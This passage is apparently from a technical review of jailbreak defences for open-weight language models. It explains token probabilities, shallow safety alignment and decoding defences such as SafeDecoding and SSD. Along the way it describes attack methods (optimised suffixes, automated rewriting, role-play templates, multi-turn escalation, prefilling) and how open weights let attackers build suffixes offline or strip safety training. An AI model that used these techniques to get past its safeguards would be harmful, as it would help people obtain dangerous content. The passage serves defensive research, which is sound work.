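# Defending open-weight language models against jailbreaks: changing token probabilities compared with guard models

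## Next-token probabilities, jailbreaks and open weights

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets such a safety-trained model to produce content it should refuse. Safety training alone has not stopped jailbreaks, so people who deploy a model often add their own defence.

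An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Two main kinds of defence aim to protect such a model, called the target model, against jailbreaks. A decoding defence changes the probabilities from which the target model picks its next tokens as it writes a reply. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early one. A guard model is a separate model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. How well either defence works depends partly on how the target model picks its tokens and partly on who runs the software around it.

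### From scores to words

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With u for a token's logit and t for a setting called temperature, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it as:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens.

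Suppose a reply can start with only three tokens: "Sure" with a logit of 3, "Here" with 2 and "Sorry" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, "Sure" rises to 87.9% and "Sorry" drops to 0.2%.

The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Sure". Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, rescales the remaining probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. With p at 0.9, the set in the example contains only "Sure" and "Here", so "Sorry" cannot be drawn. The size of the set depends on the context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual default for p, compares "2 + 2 =", where a single token holds 99% of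 the probability, with "I enjoy eating", where the set might contain more than 50 tokens.

Real jailbreaks look much like the toy case. When Xu and colleagues examined Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chat model, under attack, "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "Sorry", "I" and "As", which often begin refusals, were still among the candidates. A modest change to the scores would be enough for greedy decoding to choose one of them instead of "Sure". In the toy case, raising the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to 4 lifts its probability from 3.5% to 66.5%. Decoding defences rely on shifts like this but differ in how they choose which tokens to raise.

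### Why "Sure" and "Sorry" matter so much

Every token the software picks becomes part of the input for the next step. In ordinary text, a refusal nearly always follows "Sorry, I cannot", and the requested content nearly always follows "Sure, here is". A model learns this pattern during its general training, before any safety training.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have had no safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers forced each reply to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing the model itself, the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

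Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the term "autoregressive consistency" for the underlying tendency of a model to continue the line of text it is already on. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability two base models gave to each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high.

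In reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, the first word no longer indicates whether the model will refuse, but the model's internal state at that point still does. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two such models began most replies to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended up refusing. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations at the first token of the chain of thought. It predicted refusal or compliance well in four open-weight reasoning models, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance.

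Changing the first token still works in these models, at least against plain harmful requests. When Yang and colleagues forced a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", at the start of the reasoning, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other. A defence that only looks for "Sorry" among the candidates for the first token might work less well on these models than on the older chat models.

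### Jailbreaks and how testers produce them

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking as an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches for the prompt that maximises the probability that a judge will decide the model's reply meets some harmful goal. The definition uses a probability because sampling is random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. It also relies on a judge, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing defences.

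Tests of defences draw mostly on five families of attack:

- Optimised suffixes: a search program adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps adjusting it until the model is likely to comply. The best-known method is GCG.
- Automatic rewriting: a second language model rewords the request repeatedly in the light of the target model's replies, as in PAIR.
- Role-play templates: a ready-made text wraps the request in a story or a persona, as in DeepInception.
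- Several-turn conversations: the attacker opens with harmless messages and moves towards the harmful request by degrees, as in Crescendo.
- Prefilling attacks: the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply and lets the model carry on from there.

Wang and colleagues also count disguised requests as attacks, such as requests written in a code or in a language for which the model has had little safety training. An attack from any family is adaptive if its designer knows which defence is in place and works around it.

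### Shallow safety alignment

Such simple methods work on models whose developers have put real effort into safety partly because the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues named this shallow safety alignment. They compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, along a set of harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

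The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In an extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leave the rest of the answer, given that token, at probability 1. The whole answer would then have probability 0 and the model would pass every ordinary test, but anyone who could supply the first token would get the rest.

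There are two compatible explanations for why training stops there. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the training material. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never penalises a harmful continuation. Lyu and colleagues give a mathematical reason. They prove that where a model already gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities (the signal training uses to change the weights) stays below a constant times √(2ε). After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so training on the later tokens changes the model very little. The proof assumes near-certainty, but probabilities in real text settle closer to 0.5, so Lyu and colleagues treat their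 measurements as support for a looser version of the claim.

This makes the opening of a reply an attractive place for a defender to intervene. Changing two or three tokens can determine the course of a reply several hundred tokens long. The change takes very little computing, and the rest of the reply can proceed as normal. Attackers already concentrate on the opening. Suffix optimisers typically try to raise the probability of an opening like "Sure, here is". Repeated sampling at unusual settings gives attackers many chances to get a reply without the usual refusal. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening, and in Qi and colleagues' tests this took safety-trained models from almost no harmful replies to more than half.

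Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful phrase partway through a refusal could make the model switch to a harmful answer, even after many tokens of declining. The attacker needs control over the reply, as with prefilling, but the result shows that a defence that protects only the first few tokens leaves the later ones exposed.

These findings began with models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats current safety training as shallow. This shallowness results from common training methods, and better methods can affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports one that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between positions 20 and 100 of a reply. Results for a decoding defence on an older model with shallow safety training may therefore overstate what it would add to a newer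 model with deeper safety training.

### Who controls decoding

Open-weight models run in at least three settings, and control over the choice of tokens lies with different people in each.

A provider may host the model and offer it to the public through a website or a programming interface. The provider's software then computes the probabilities and picks the tokens. Users send text and get text back, plus whatever settings the provider chooses to expose, such as temperature or top-p. The provider can install either kind of defence, and users cannot take it out. It can also rule out prefilling by not accepting the start of a reply from users. (Some services do accept it. In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude, a closed model, as a way to steer it.)

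A company may instead run the model on its own machines for its staff. Its engineers control decoding, so employees are in much the same position as a provider's users. A defence can stop a jailbreak written by an employee or contained in a customer's message, but it does little against an administrator who can edit the configuration.

At home, the person typing the prompts is usually also the operator, who sets the temperature, can write the start of the reply, and decides whether any defence runs. Users who want harmful answers will not install a safer model, though others can, perhaps for the family computer.

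Both kinds of defence therefore protect a service but not the downloaded weights. A decoding defence consists of generation code, often with a second model, and a guard model is a separate download. The developer of an open-weight model can publish and recommend both, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. Safety training is built into the weights, but *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both report that people with access to the weights can undo or bypass it cheaply.

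Open weights also help attackers target hosted services. GCG needs gradients, which a hosted service does not reveal. But if the service runs a public model, an attacker can download the same weights, optimise a suffix in private and then send it to the service. The defence is the only part of the system the attacker may not have a copy of, and if it is public too, the attacker can copy the whole system. This is a good reason to give weight to adaptive attacks when judging either approach.

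### How researchers measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that end in a harmful reply. With a guard model, an attack succeeds only if it gets past the guard and draws a harmful reply from the target model. In both cases, a person or program must judge which replies are harmful, and the choice of judge can change the measured rate a great deal.

The cheapest method is refusal-word matching. A program searches each reply for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) labelled about 215,000 replies this way with a list of 30 phrases, at no cost. The method wrongly counts rambling or off-topic replies as successes, and replies that apologise and then comply as refusals. The second error could make decoding defences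 in particular look more effective than they are, because many of them work by raising the probability of the words the program searches for.

A result from Xu and colleagues illustrates the first error. They protected Llama 2 by splitting the prompt into unusual tokens and attacked it with DeepInception. The attack succeeded 40% of the time as measured by refusal-word matching, but GPT-4 gave the same replies an average harm score of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

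Refusal-word matching also agrees poorly with human raters. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had people rate how much each of 1,361 replies, drawn from 17 jailbreak methods and four models, helped the attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-word matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average. Its ranking of the 17 methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), so it was also unreliable for judging which attacks were stronger.

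The main alternative is a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. Many papers use the 1 to 5 harmfulness score from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The judge, originally GPT-4, receives a usage policy, the request, the reply and a scoring guide. A score of 1 means the model refused, 3 means it engaged with the request without taking care, and 5 means it complied in full. Papers then report either the average score or the share of replies at or above a threshold, which varies between papers. The 2023 paper counted only replies that scored 5 in its harmfulness rate, while *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) counts 3 and above as a failure. Four replies with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 give a rate of 25% under the first rule and 75% under the second. Papers also use different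 judges. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, applies the same scale with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Model judges are better than word lists, but they also tend to overcount successes. In Souly and colleagues' data, the GPT-4 judge's scores exceeded the human ratings by 0.21. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overestimate of 27% from GPT-4 judging, and attributes it to replies that contain harmful material but are irrelevant, too vague to use or wrong.

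Newer judges are more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each one, agreed with people on 92.3% and 95.2% of replies. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict, and on the harder set, human labels confirmed only 64.7% of the jailbreaks it called successful. The JADES team also built one of the two datasets, which may have helped JADES on that set, but it came first on the other too.

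Guard models can also judge whether an attack succeeded. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its mistakes overstated the attack's success. But a guard model should not be the judge when it is also the filter being tested. If it wrongly passes a harmful reply as a filter, it will probably pass it again as a judge, and the miss won't be counted.

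A defence that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Ri and colleagues measured over-refusal on 2,885 harmless prompts, using a vote among four guard models to decide whether each reply was a refusal. Studies of guard models usually report the false positive rate instead, which is the share of harmless requests that the guard flags or blocks. The two rates are similar for a guard that blocks everything it flags, but over-refusal also includes refusals by the target model itself.

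The usual measure of a decoding defence's speed is the token time ratio, which is the average time per generated token with the defence divided by the average time without it. A ratio of 1.07 means that each token takes 7% longer on average. The ratio suits guard models less well than defences that act during generation, because a guard that checks the prompt adds one delay before the first token, and a guard that checks the finished reply may hold all of it back until the check is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the extra delay for the whole response, as well as the extra graphics memory the defence uses. Readers can convert between a token time ratio from one paper and a delay in seconds from another only if both papers also give the length of the replies and the speed of the undefended model.

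## The case for changing token probabilities: SafeDecoding

The Vicuna-7B example showed that refusal openers such as "Sorry", "I" and "As" can stay among the likely first tokens even under attack. Xu and colleagues built SafeDecoding on this observation. They argue that an attack succeeds because tokens that serve the attacker's goal are more probable than those that begin a refusal, so a defence only has to make the refusal tokens more probable.

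Xu and colleagues point out that developers generally do not know which replies an attacker is after. This approach relies instead on what a refusal looks like, which developers know and which varies little between requests. Raising the probability of a refusal's opening could therefore work against attacks that nobody has catalogued.

SafeDecoding varies how much it raises the probability of refusal words such as "Sorry", because a fixed boost would make the model refuse harmless requests too. It sets the size of the boost by comparing the target model with an expert model, which is a copy of the target with extra training in refusing harmful requests. The boost is large when the expert gives a refusal a much higher probability than the target does, and little changes when the two models agree.

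Xu and colleagues also write that the surviving refusal tokens reveal the model's "inherent awareness" of jailbreaks. The evidence for that is thin, since "I" and "As" begin many kinds of replies. The method does not depend on this claim, because it only needs refusal tokens to rank high enough for the defence to raise their probability.

### An earlier use of expert models

The idea of steering one language model with another came from work on offensive text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from drifting into toxic language after an innocent prompt. They fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-2 on public comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One, the expert, learned from about 1.4 million non-toxic comments, and the other, the anti-expert, from about 160,000 toxic ones. At each step the software combines the logits of all three models:

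$$\tilde{P} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\right)$$

The logits of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert are z, z⁺ and z⁻, and α sets the strength of the steering. For each token, the formula takes the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raises it to the power α, and multiplies the original probability by the result. It then rescales the probabilities. At α = 2, the value used against toxicity, a token with twice the probability under the expert as under the anti-expert has its original probability multiplied by four before rescaling. Before steering, the software discards all but the original model's top tokens, so the steering can only reorder plausible continuations.

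Liu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations for each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of prompts without steering and for 12.8% with it. The non-toxic expert alone still produced one for 46.4%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two helper models. The method did about as well as the best competing method even when the helpers were trained for only about three minutes on roughly 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text.

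*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) places SafeDecoding in this line of work, which it calls model arithmetic. SafeDecoding replaces the anti-expert with the target model, so the steering depends on how far the extra training has moved the expert from the target. It also combines probabilities, whereas DExperts combines logits, and this causes a complication with negative numbers.

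### Training an expert on its own refusals

SafeDecoding needs very little training data. The paper's appendix describes 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, including weapons, fraud, self-harm and animal abuse, though the main text gives 32 queries in 16 categories. The researchers avoided wording similar to that in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests they used in testing.

The target model answers each of 36 queries twice, at a temperature of 0.7 and with top-p at 0.9 so that the replies vary. GPT-4 checks whether each reply explicitly rejects the request. The training set includes only the explicit rejections, so it has at most 72 query-reply pairs. Dolphin, one of the models tested, is an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that seldom refuses anything, so the researchers had to write a system prompt telling it to reject every request and give its reasons.

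Xu and colleagues advise against training the expert on public safety datasets, although these contain far more examples, because training on text from elsewhere tends to shift a model's probabilities most at the start of a reply. The expert and the target could then have quite different lists of likely first tokens. SafeDecoding chooses only from tokens that both models rank highly, so it might be left with tokens that are ungrammatical or make no sense in context. Training on the model's own refusals keeps the two lists closer together.

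The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning makes two passes through the data and takes less than a minute for each model tested. The expert keeps the target's vocabulary, so SafeDecoding can compare the two models' probabilities token by token.

The training set contains only refusals, with no ordinary answers to harmless requests, so it doesn't teach the expert when to refuse. On MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions on a scale from 1 to 10, the Vicuna expert used alone scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna. Xu and colleagues found that it tended to refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. PAIR attacks still succeeded against it 18% of the time. SafeDecoding therefore uses the expert only to adjust the target's choices.

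### Finding the tokens both models would consider

At each step where the defence is active, both models read the prompt and the reply so far, and each ranks its candidates for the next token. The software takes the top k tokens from each list and keeps those that appear in both. It uses the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens, with c set to 5.

Suppose the two models rank the first token of a reply to a jailbreak like this:

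| Rank | Target model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | Sorry |
| 2 | Here | I |
| 3 | I | As |
| 4 | Sorry | Sure |
| 5 | The | Unfortunately |
| 6 | As | Here |

The two lists share none of their top two tokens. At k = 3 they share "I", and at k = 4 they share "I", "Sorry" and "Sure". They first share five tokens at k = 6: "Sure", "Here", "I", "Sorry" and "As". The search stops there, and "The" and "Unfortunately" are excluded.

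The target has learned from a vast amount of text, so its list should contain openings that lead to good answers, while the expert's list should contain safe openings. A small c leaves few tokens to choose from, which can make replies less varied and less helpful.

The intersection probably explains much of why an expert that refuses too readily does not make the combined system do the same. When someone asks how to look after a wooden table, the target is likely to rank "Sorry" too low for it to become a candidate, however high a probability the expert gives it.

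The same rule can also exclude a needed refusal. If a jailbreak, or the target's own training, pushes refusal tokens far enough down the target's list, the expert cannot restore them. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and use the union of the two lists when their system detects a possible attack.

### Combining the probabilities

The software then gives each remaining token x a score:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

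Here p is the target's probability for the token and p′ is the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3.

Suppose that, under attack, the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.75. The scores are:

- "Sure": 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.30
- "Sorry": 0.05 + 3 × (0.75 − 0.05) = 2.15

"Sorry" scores much higher, but neither score is a probability. Rearranging the formula as P = (1 − α)p + αp′ shows why. At α = 0 it gives the target's probabilities, at α = 1 it gives the expert's, and in between it gives a blend of the two. Above 1 it extrapolates, moving past the expert's probabilities in the direction away from the target's. At α = 3 the score is three times the expert's probability minus twice the target's, so it is negative for any token to which the target assigns more than 1.5 times the expert's probability.

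The paper describes the last step only as normalising the scores so that they add up to 1. Dividing by the total would not be enough here, because it would turn −1.30 and 2.15 into about −1.53 and 2.53, which add up to 1 but cannot be probabilities. This makes no difference with greedy decoding, which the paper's main tests use, because the software takes the token with the highest score.

Random sampling needs proper probabilities. Wang and colleagues give softmax as an example of how to produce them. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "Sorry" 96.9% and "Sure" 3.1%. Setting negative scores to zero instead would give "Sorry" 100%. Softmax leaves a small chance that the harmful opening will be selected. When Xu and colleagues tried top-p sampling on Vicuna, attacks succeeded more often as p rose, because the software sometimes drew harmful tokens whose scores the defence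 had lowered.

### A harmless request can get a refusal

Now suppose that someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The target again gives "Sure" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05. The expert is warier of the word "kill" but still prefers to answer, with 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.30 for "Sorry". The scores are:

- "Sure": 0.80 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.80) = 0.20
- "Sorry": 0.05 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.80

The combination refuses, although both models would have answered.

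This happens because α is above 1. The formula puts "Sorry" ahead whenever the expert's lead for "Sure" over "Sorry" is less than (1 − 1/α) times the target's lead. The target's lead here is 0.75, so at α = 3 the expert's lead would have to be at least 0.50 to avoid a refusal, but it is only 0.30. At α = 1, the combination would refuse only if the expert gave "Sorry" a higher probability than "Sure".

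Working with logits, as DExperts does, would not help. If the target took the anti-expert's place and α stayed at 3, the same four probabilities would give "Sorry" about 97% of the two tokens' combined probability.

Xu and colleagues expect the two models to agree on harmless requests. If the expert had given "Sure" 0.78 and "Sorry" 0.06, the scores would have been 0.74 and 0.08, and the model would have answered. This expectation is reasonable for most everyday questions, but less so for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. On those, the expert is more likely to give refusal tokens some probability, and the target is more likely to have one among its top candidates. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, SafeDecoding increased refusals of such borderline prompts.

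Lowering α to 1.5 would fix this example. The model would answer the harmless request, with scores of 0.50 for "Sure" and about 0.43 for "Sorry", and would still refuse the attack. But a jailbreak that partly works on the expert could produce exactly the same four probabilities as the question about the frozen program, and then no value of α could separate the two. Choosing α therefore means trading refusals of harmless requests against answers to jailbreaks. When Xu and colleagues varied α on Vicuna, attacks succeeded less often as it rose, until the success rate levelled off at an α of about 3.

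Pushing token probabilities past the expert's may also explain why SafeDecoding stopped some attacks that succeeded against the expert alone. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 4% against SafeDecoding and 18% against the expert alone.

### Only the first two tokens

SafeDecoding applies this procedure to the first m tokens of a reply, with m set to 2, and the target model writes the rest by itself. Xu and colleagues argue that applying it to the whole reply could make the model too cautious with ordinary users and would require running two models at every step.

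The design relies on replies tending to continue as they began. One token might not be enough to settle a reply's direction, since "I" can lead to "I cannot" or to "I can help with that". In the Vicuna tests, raising m above 2 brought little further improvement. The results were also stable when c was 7 or more, slightly above the value of 5 used in the main tests.

SafeDecoding protects only the first two generated tokens, which limits the kinds of attack it can handle. In a prefilling attack, these tokens come too late to set the reply's direction, and Wang and colleagues later found that SafeDecoding gave almost no protection.

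### Results from 2024

Xu and colleagues presented their results at the ACL conference in August 2024. They tested five open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters against six attacks. Three of these, GCG, PAIR and DeepInception, belong to the families described earlier. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, SAP30 is a ready-made set of attack prompts, and the sixth attack uses 77 jailbreak templates that circulated online. The table gives attack success rates in per cent without and then with SafeDecoding, measured by refusal-word matching.

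| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 → 4 | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 40 → 5 |
| Llama 2 | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Guanaco | 98 → 18 | 98 → 10 | 72 → 6 | 100 → 2 | 80 → 16 | 59 → 4 |
| Falcon | 90 → 8 | 82 → 0 | 72 → 12 | 96 → 0 | 88 → 7 | 62 → 8 |
| Dolphin | 96 → 24 | 98 → 40 | 82 → 64 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 65 | 89 → 44 |

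The Vicuna results are the strongest evidence for the method. Most of these attacks succeeded against the original model, and none of the six other defences in the comparison brought DeepInception's success rate below 88%. The second measure, GPT-4's rating of harm from 1 to 5, gave results consistent with the word matching. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average rating was between 1.08 and 1.44 for every attack.

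However, these tests were small. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used 50 harmful requests, so the 4% for GCG on Vicuna represents two successful attacks. The researchers prepared the attack prompts for each model rather than for each defence, so none of the attacks was adaptive. They expected attackers to look for ways around SafeDecoding and suggested choosing α and m at random to make that harder.

Llama 2 already resisted most of the attacks, so SafeDecoding had less room to improve its safety. The case for using SafeDecoding on that model therefore depends mainly on how much of the model's helpfulness it preserves. ICD, a defence that puts an example of a refusal in the prompt, reduced the success rate of all six attacks on Llama 2 to 0%, but it also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96. SafeDecoding reduced the score only to 6.07. Vicuna scored 6.63 with SafeDecoding, compared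 with 6.70 for the original model and 3.46 for the expert.

SafeDecoding fails most clearly on Dolphin. DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defence, and the average harm rating given by GPT-4 rose from 3.04 to 3.60 with it. Harmful requests from AdvBench with no jailbreak still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%. The improvement against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR is hard to interpret because the paper marks only the figures with the defence as coming from prompts built against Llama 2. The method assumes that refusal tokens are still among the target's likely candidates, and in an uncensored model they may not be. Xu and colleagues do not test that explanation, but it fits the results. SafeDecoding seems to strengthen the target's existing tendency to refuse, and it works much less well where that tendency is weak.

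The researchers also tried a single "universal" expert, trained on Vicuna with refusals collected from several models. It protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as each model's own expert. Attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against the first two and 6% to 20% of the time against Guanaco. All three models come from the Llama family and share a vocabulary. This suggests that an operator running several related models could use one expert for all of them.

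SafeDecoding beat the detection methods it was tested against, but this is weak evidence that it would beat a purpose-built guard model. Two of the six rival defences detect attacks, and neither uses a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. One uses GPT-2 to measure how unnatural the prompt is, and the other asks the target model whether its own reply was harmful. The second scored just 1.31 on MT-Bench with Llama 2, apparently because the model kept flagging harmless replies. The researchers also tried using the expert to classify prompts, which worked less well than SafeDecoding, but they had trained it to refuse, not to classify.

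### Replies that refuse and then comply

Xu and colleagues report that the model first refused a harmful request and then complied in 31 of 250 responses. That is about one in eight, though they call such cases rare.

SafeDecoding gives the example of Guanaco under a DeepInception attack. The prompt asks for a science-fiction story with several layers, in which the characters work out how to build a weapon for an assassination. Guanaco first apologises that, as an AI assistant, it cannot write a story with more than five characters. It then continues with "However" and outlines how characters in such a story might discuss the weapon, layer by layer.

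The reply opens with a refusal, as SafeDecoding intends, but the apology is for the number of characters, not the weapon. By then the target model is generating without SafeDecoding, and the whole jailbreak prompt is still in its context. When Qi and colleagues forced refusals on base models, they supplied a complete phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", and used plain harmful instructions. Two tokens such as "I am" are a much weaker commitment to refusing, and a jailbreak pushes the model harder toward complying than a plain instruction does.

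Refusal-word matching counts a reply like this one as safe because it contains "I am sorry". The attack success rates for Guanaco and Dolphin are therefore probably too low. On Guanaco with SafeDecoding, DeepInception succeeded 2% of the time by word matching, but GPT-4 gave the same replies an average harm rating of 2.54. On Vicuna with SafeDecoding, the same attack had a 0% success rate by word matching and an average harm rating of 1.08.

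A larger m would apply the expert to more tokens and might catch some of these reversals, but it would also bring back the excessive caution and extra computing that led the researchers to stop at two tokens.

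## Later decoding defences: smaller helpers, or none

SafeDecoding needs an expert model as large as the target, and the two must share a vocabulary. Its strength setting, α, is the same for harmless questions as for jailbreaks. The expert also cannot restore refusal tokens that the target ranks too low. Researchers have since worked on each of these limitations, mostly by finding another source for the safety signal. Some methods use one or two much smaller models, and others use only the target.

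### A smaller expert

Wang, Zhu and Cheng built Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) around TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, and used SSD to protect models with 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned TinyLlama with a method from Qi and colleagues that teaches a model to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The operator trains only the small model and can use it with any target model that shares its vocabulary.

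The first attempt to protect Llama-2-13B put TinyLlama into SafeDecoding's formula with a fixed α. It was tested on a set of school maths problems and a prefilling attack that supplied 20 tokens of a harmful answer. A high α ruined the model's performance on the maths problems, and a low α failed to stop the attack.

SafeDecoding's own expert has the same knowledge as the target model and is mainly just more cautious. TinyLlama is also much worse at maths than Llama-2-13B, so some of the difference between their probabilities comes from TinyLlama's lack of knowledge. A fixed α amplifies both this and the difference in caution. Taking the intersection of the two models' top tokens makes this worse, because TinyLlama's list may not include the correct next token.

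SSD therefore has to detect when the models disagree about safety, and it does this using speculative sampling, a technique for speeding up large models. The small model drafts a few tokens ahead (three in SSD). The large model then checks all of them in parallel, which is much faster than running it once per token. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check, and replaces that one. The check normally uses the large model's probabilities, but SSD uses a mixture of both models' probabilities.

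The match ratio is the share of tokens in each block of seven that TinyLlama drafted and the mixture accepted. On a harmless question, both models tend to continue in the same way and the ratio is high. Under a jailbreak, the target starts to comply while TinyLlama drafts a refusal, so more drafts fail. Wang, Zhu and Cheng compared maths problems with harmful requests and found a clear difference in the ratio, especially early in the reply. SSD uses it to switch between two modes:

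- In intersection mode, the software chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, as SafeDecoding does. If none of the target's very top tokens is among them, it falls back on the target's own top ten.
- In union mode, it chooses from the top ten tokens of either model, so the target can no longer exclude a refusal by ranking it low.

For Llama 2, α is 0.3 in intersection mode and 0.8 in union mode. Both values are below 1, so the result is an ordinary weighted average of the two models' probabilities. In the earlier jailbreak example, the target gave "Sure" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, and the expert gave them 0.10 and 0.75. The model complies in intersection mode, where "Sure" scores 0.59 and "Sorry" 0.26, but refuses in union mode, where they score 0.24 and 0.61.

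Every reply starts in intersection mode and can first switch modes after seven tokens, so a reply to this jailbreak could begin by complying. TinyLlama's training in breaking off harmful answers matters here because an expert with shallow safety alignment would probably just continue the answer.

The threshold for the match ratio starts at 0.6. If five of seven draft tokens are accepted (0.71), SSD stays in intersection mode, and if only four are accepted (0.57), it switches to union mode. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses this comparison. Whenever a block ends without a change of mode, the threshold drops by 0.1, because the two models agree more as a reply gets longer. It reaches zero after six such blocks, or 42 tokens. A reply that turns harmful after that would be very unlikely to trigger union mode.

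SSD is mainly meant to stop prefilling attacks, and it does this far better than SafeDecoding. It does slightly worse against other jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as judged by the language model Qwen-max.

| Target | Defence | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | None | 86 | 80 | 58 |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicuna | SSD | 10 | 18 | 8 |
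| Llama-2-7B | None | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B | SafeDecoding | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | SSD | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest that the gap on Vicuna arises because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. If so, a small expert does not work equally well with every target model, even when their vocabularies match.

### Two small models, and mixing with logits

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, solved the problem of the ignorant expert in another way. They use two small models: a base model and a copy of it with extra training in refusing harmful requests. Both are equally bad at maths, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the safety training. The software adds that difference to the target's logits:

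$$\tilde{z} = z + \beta\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

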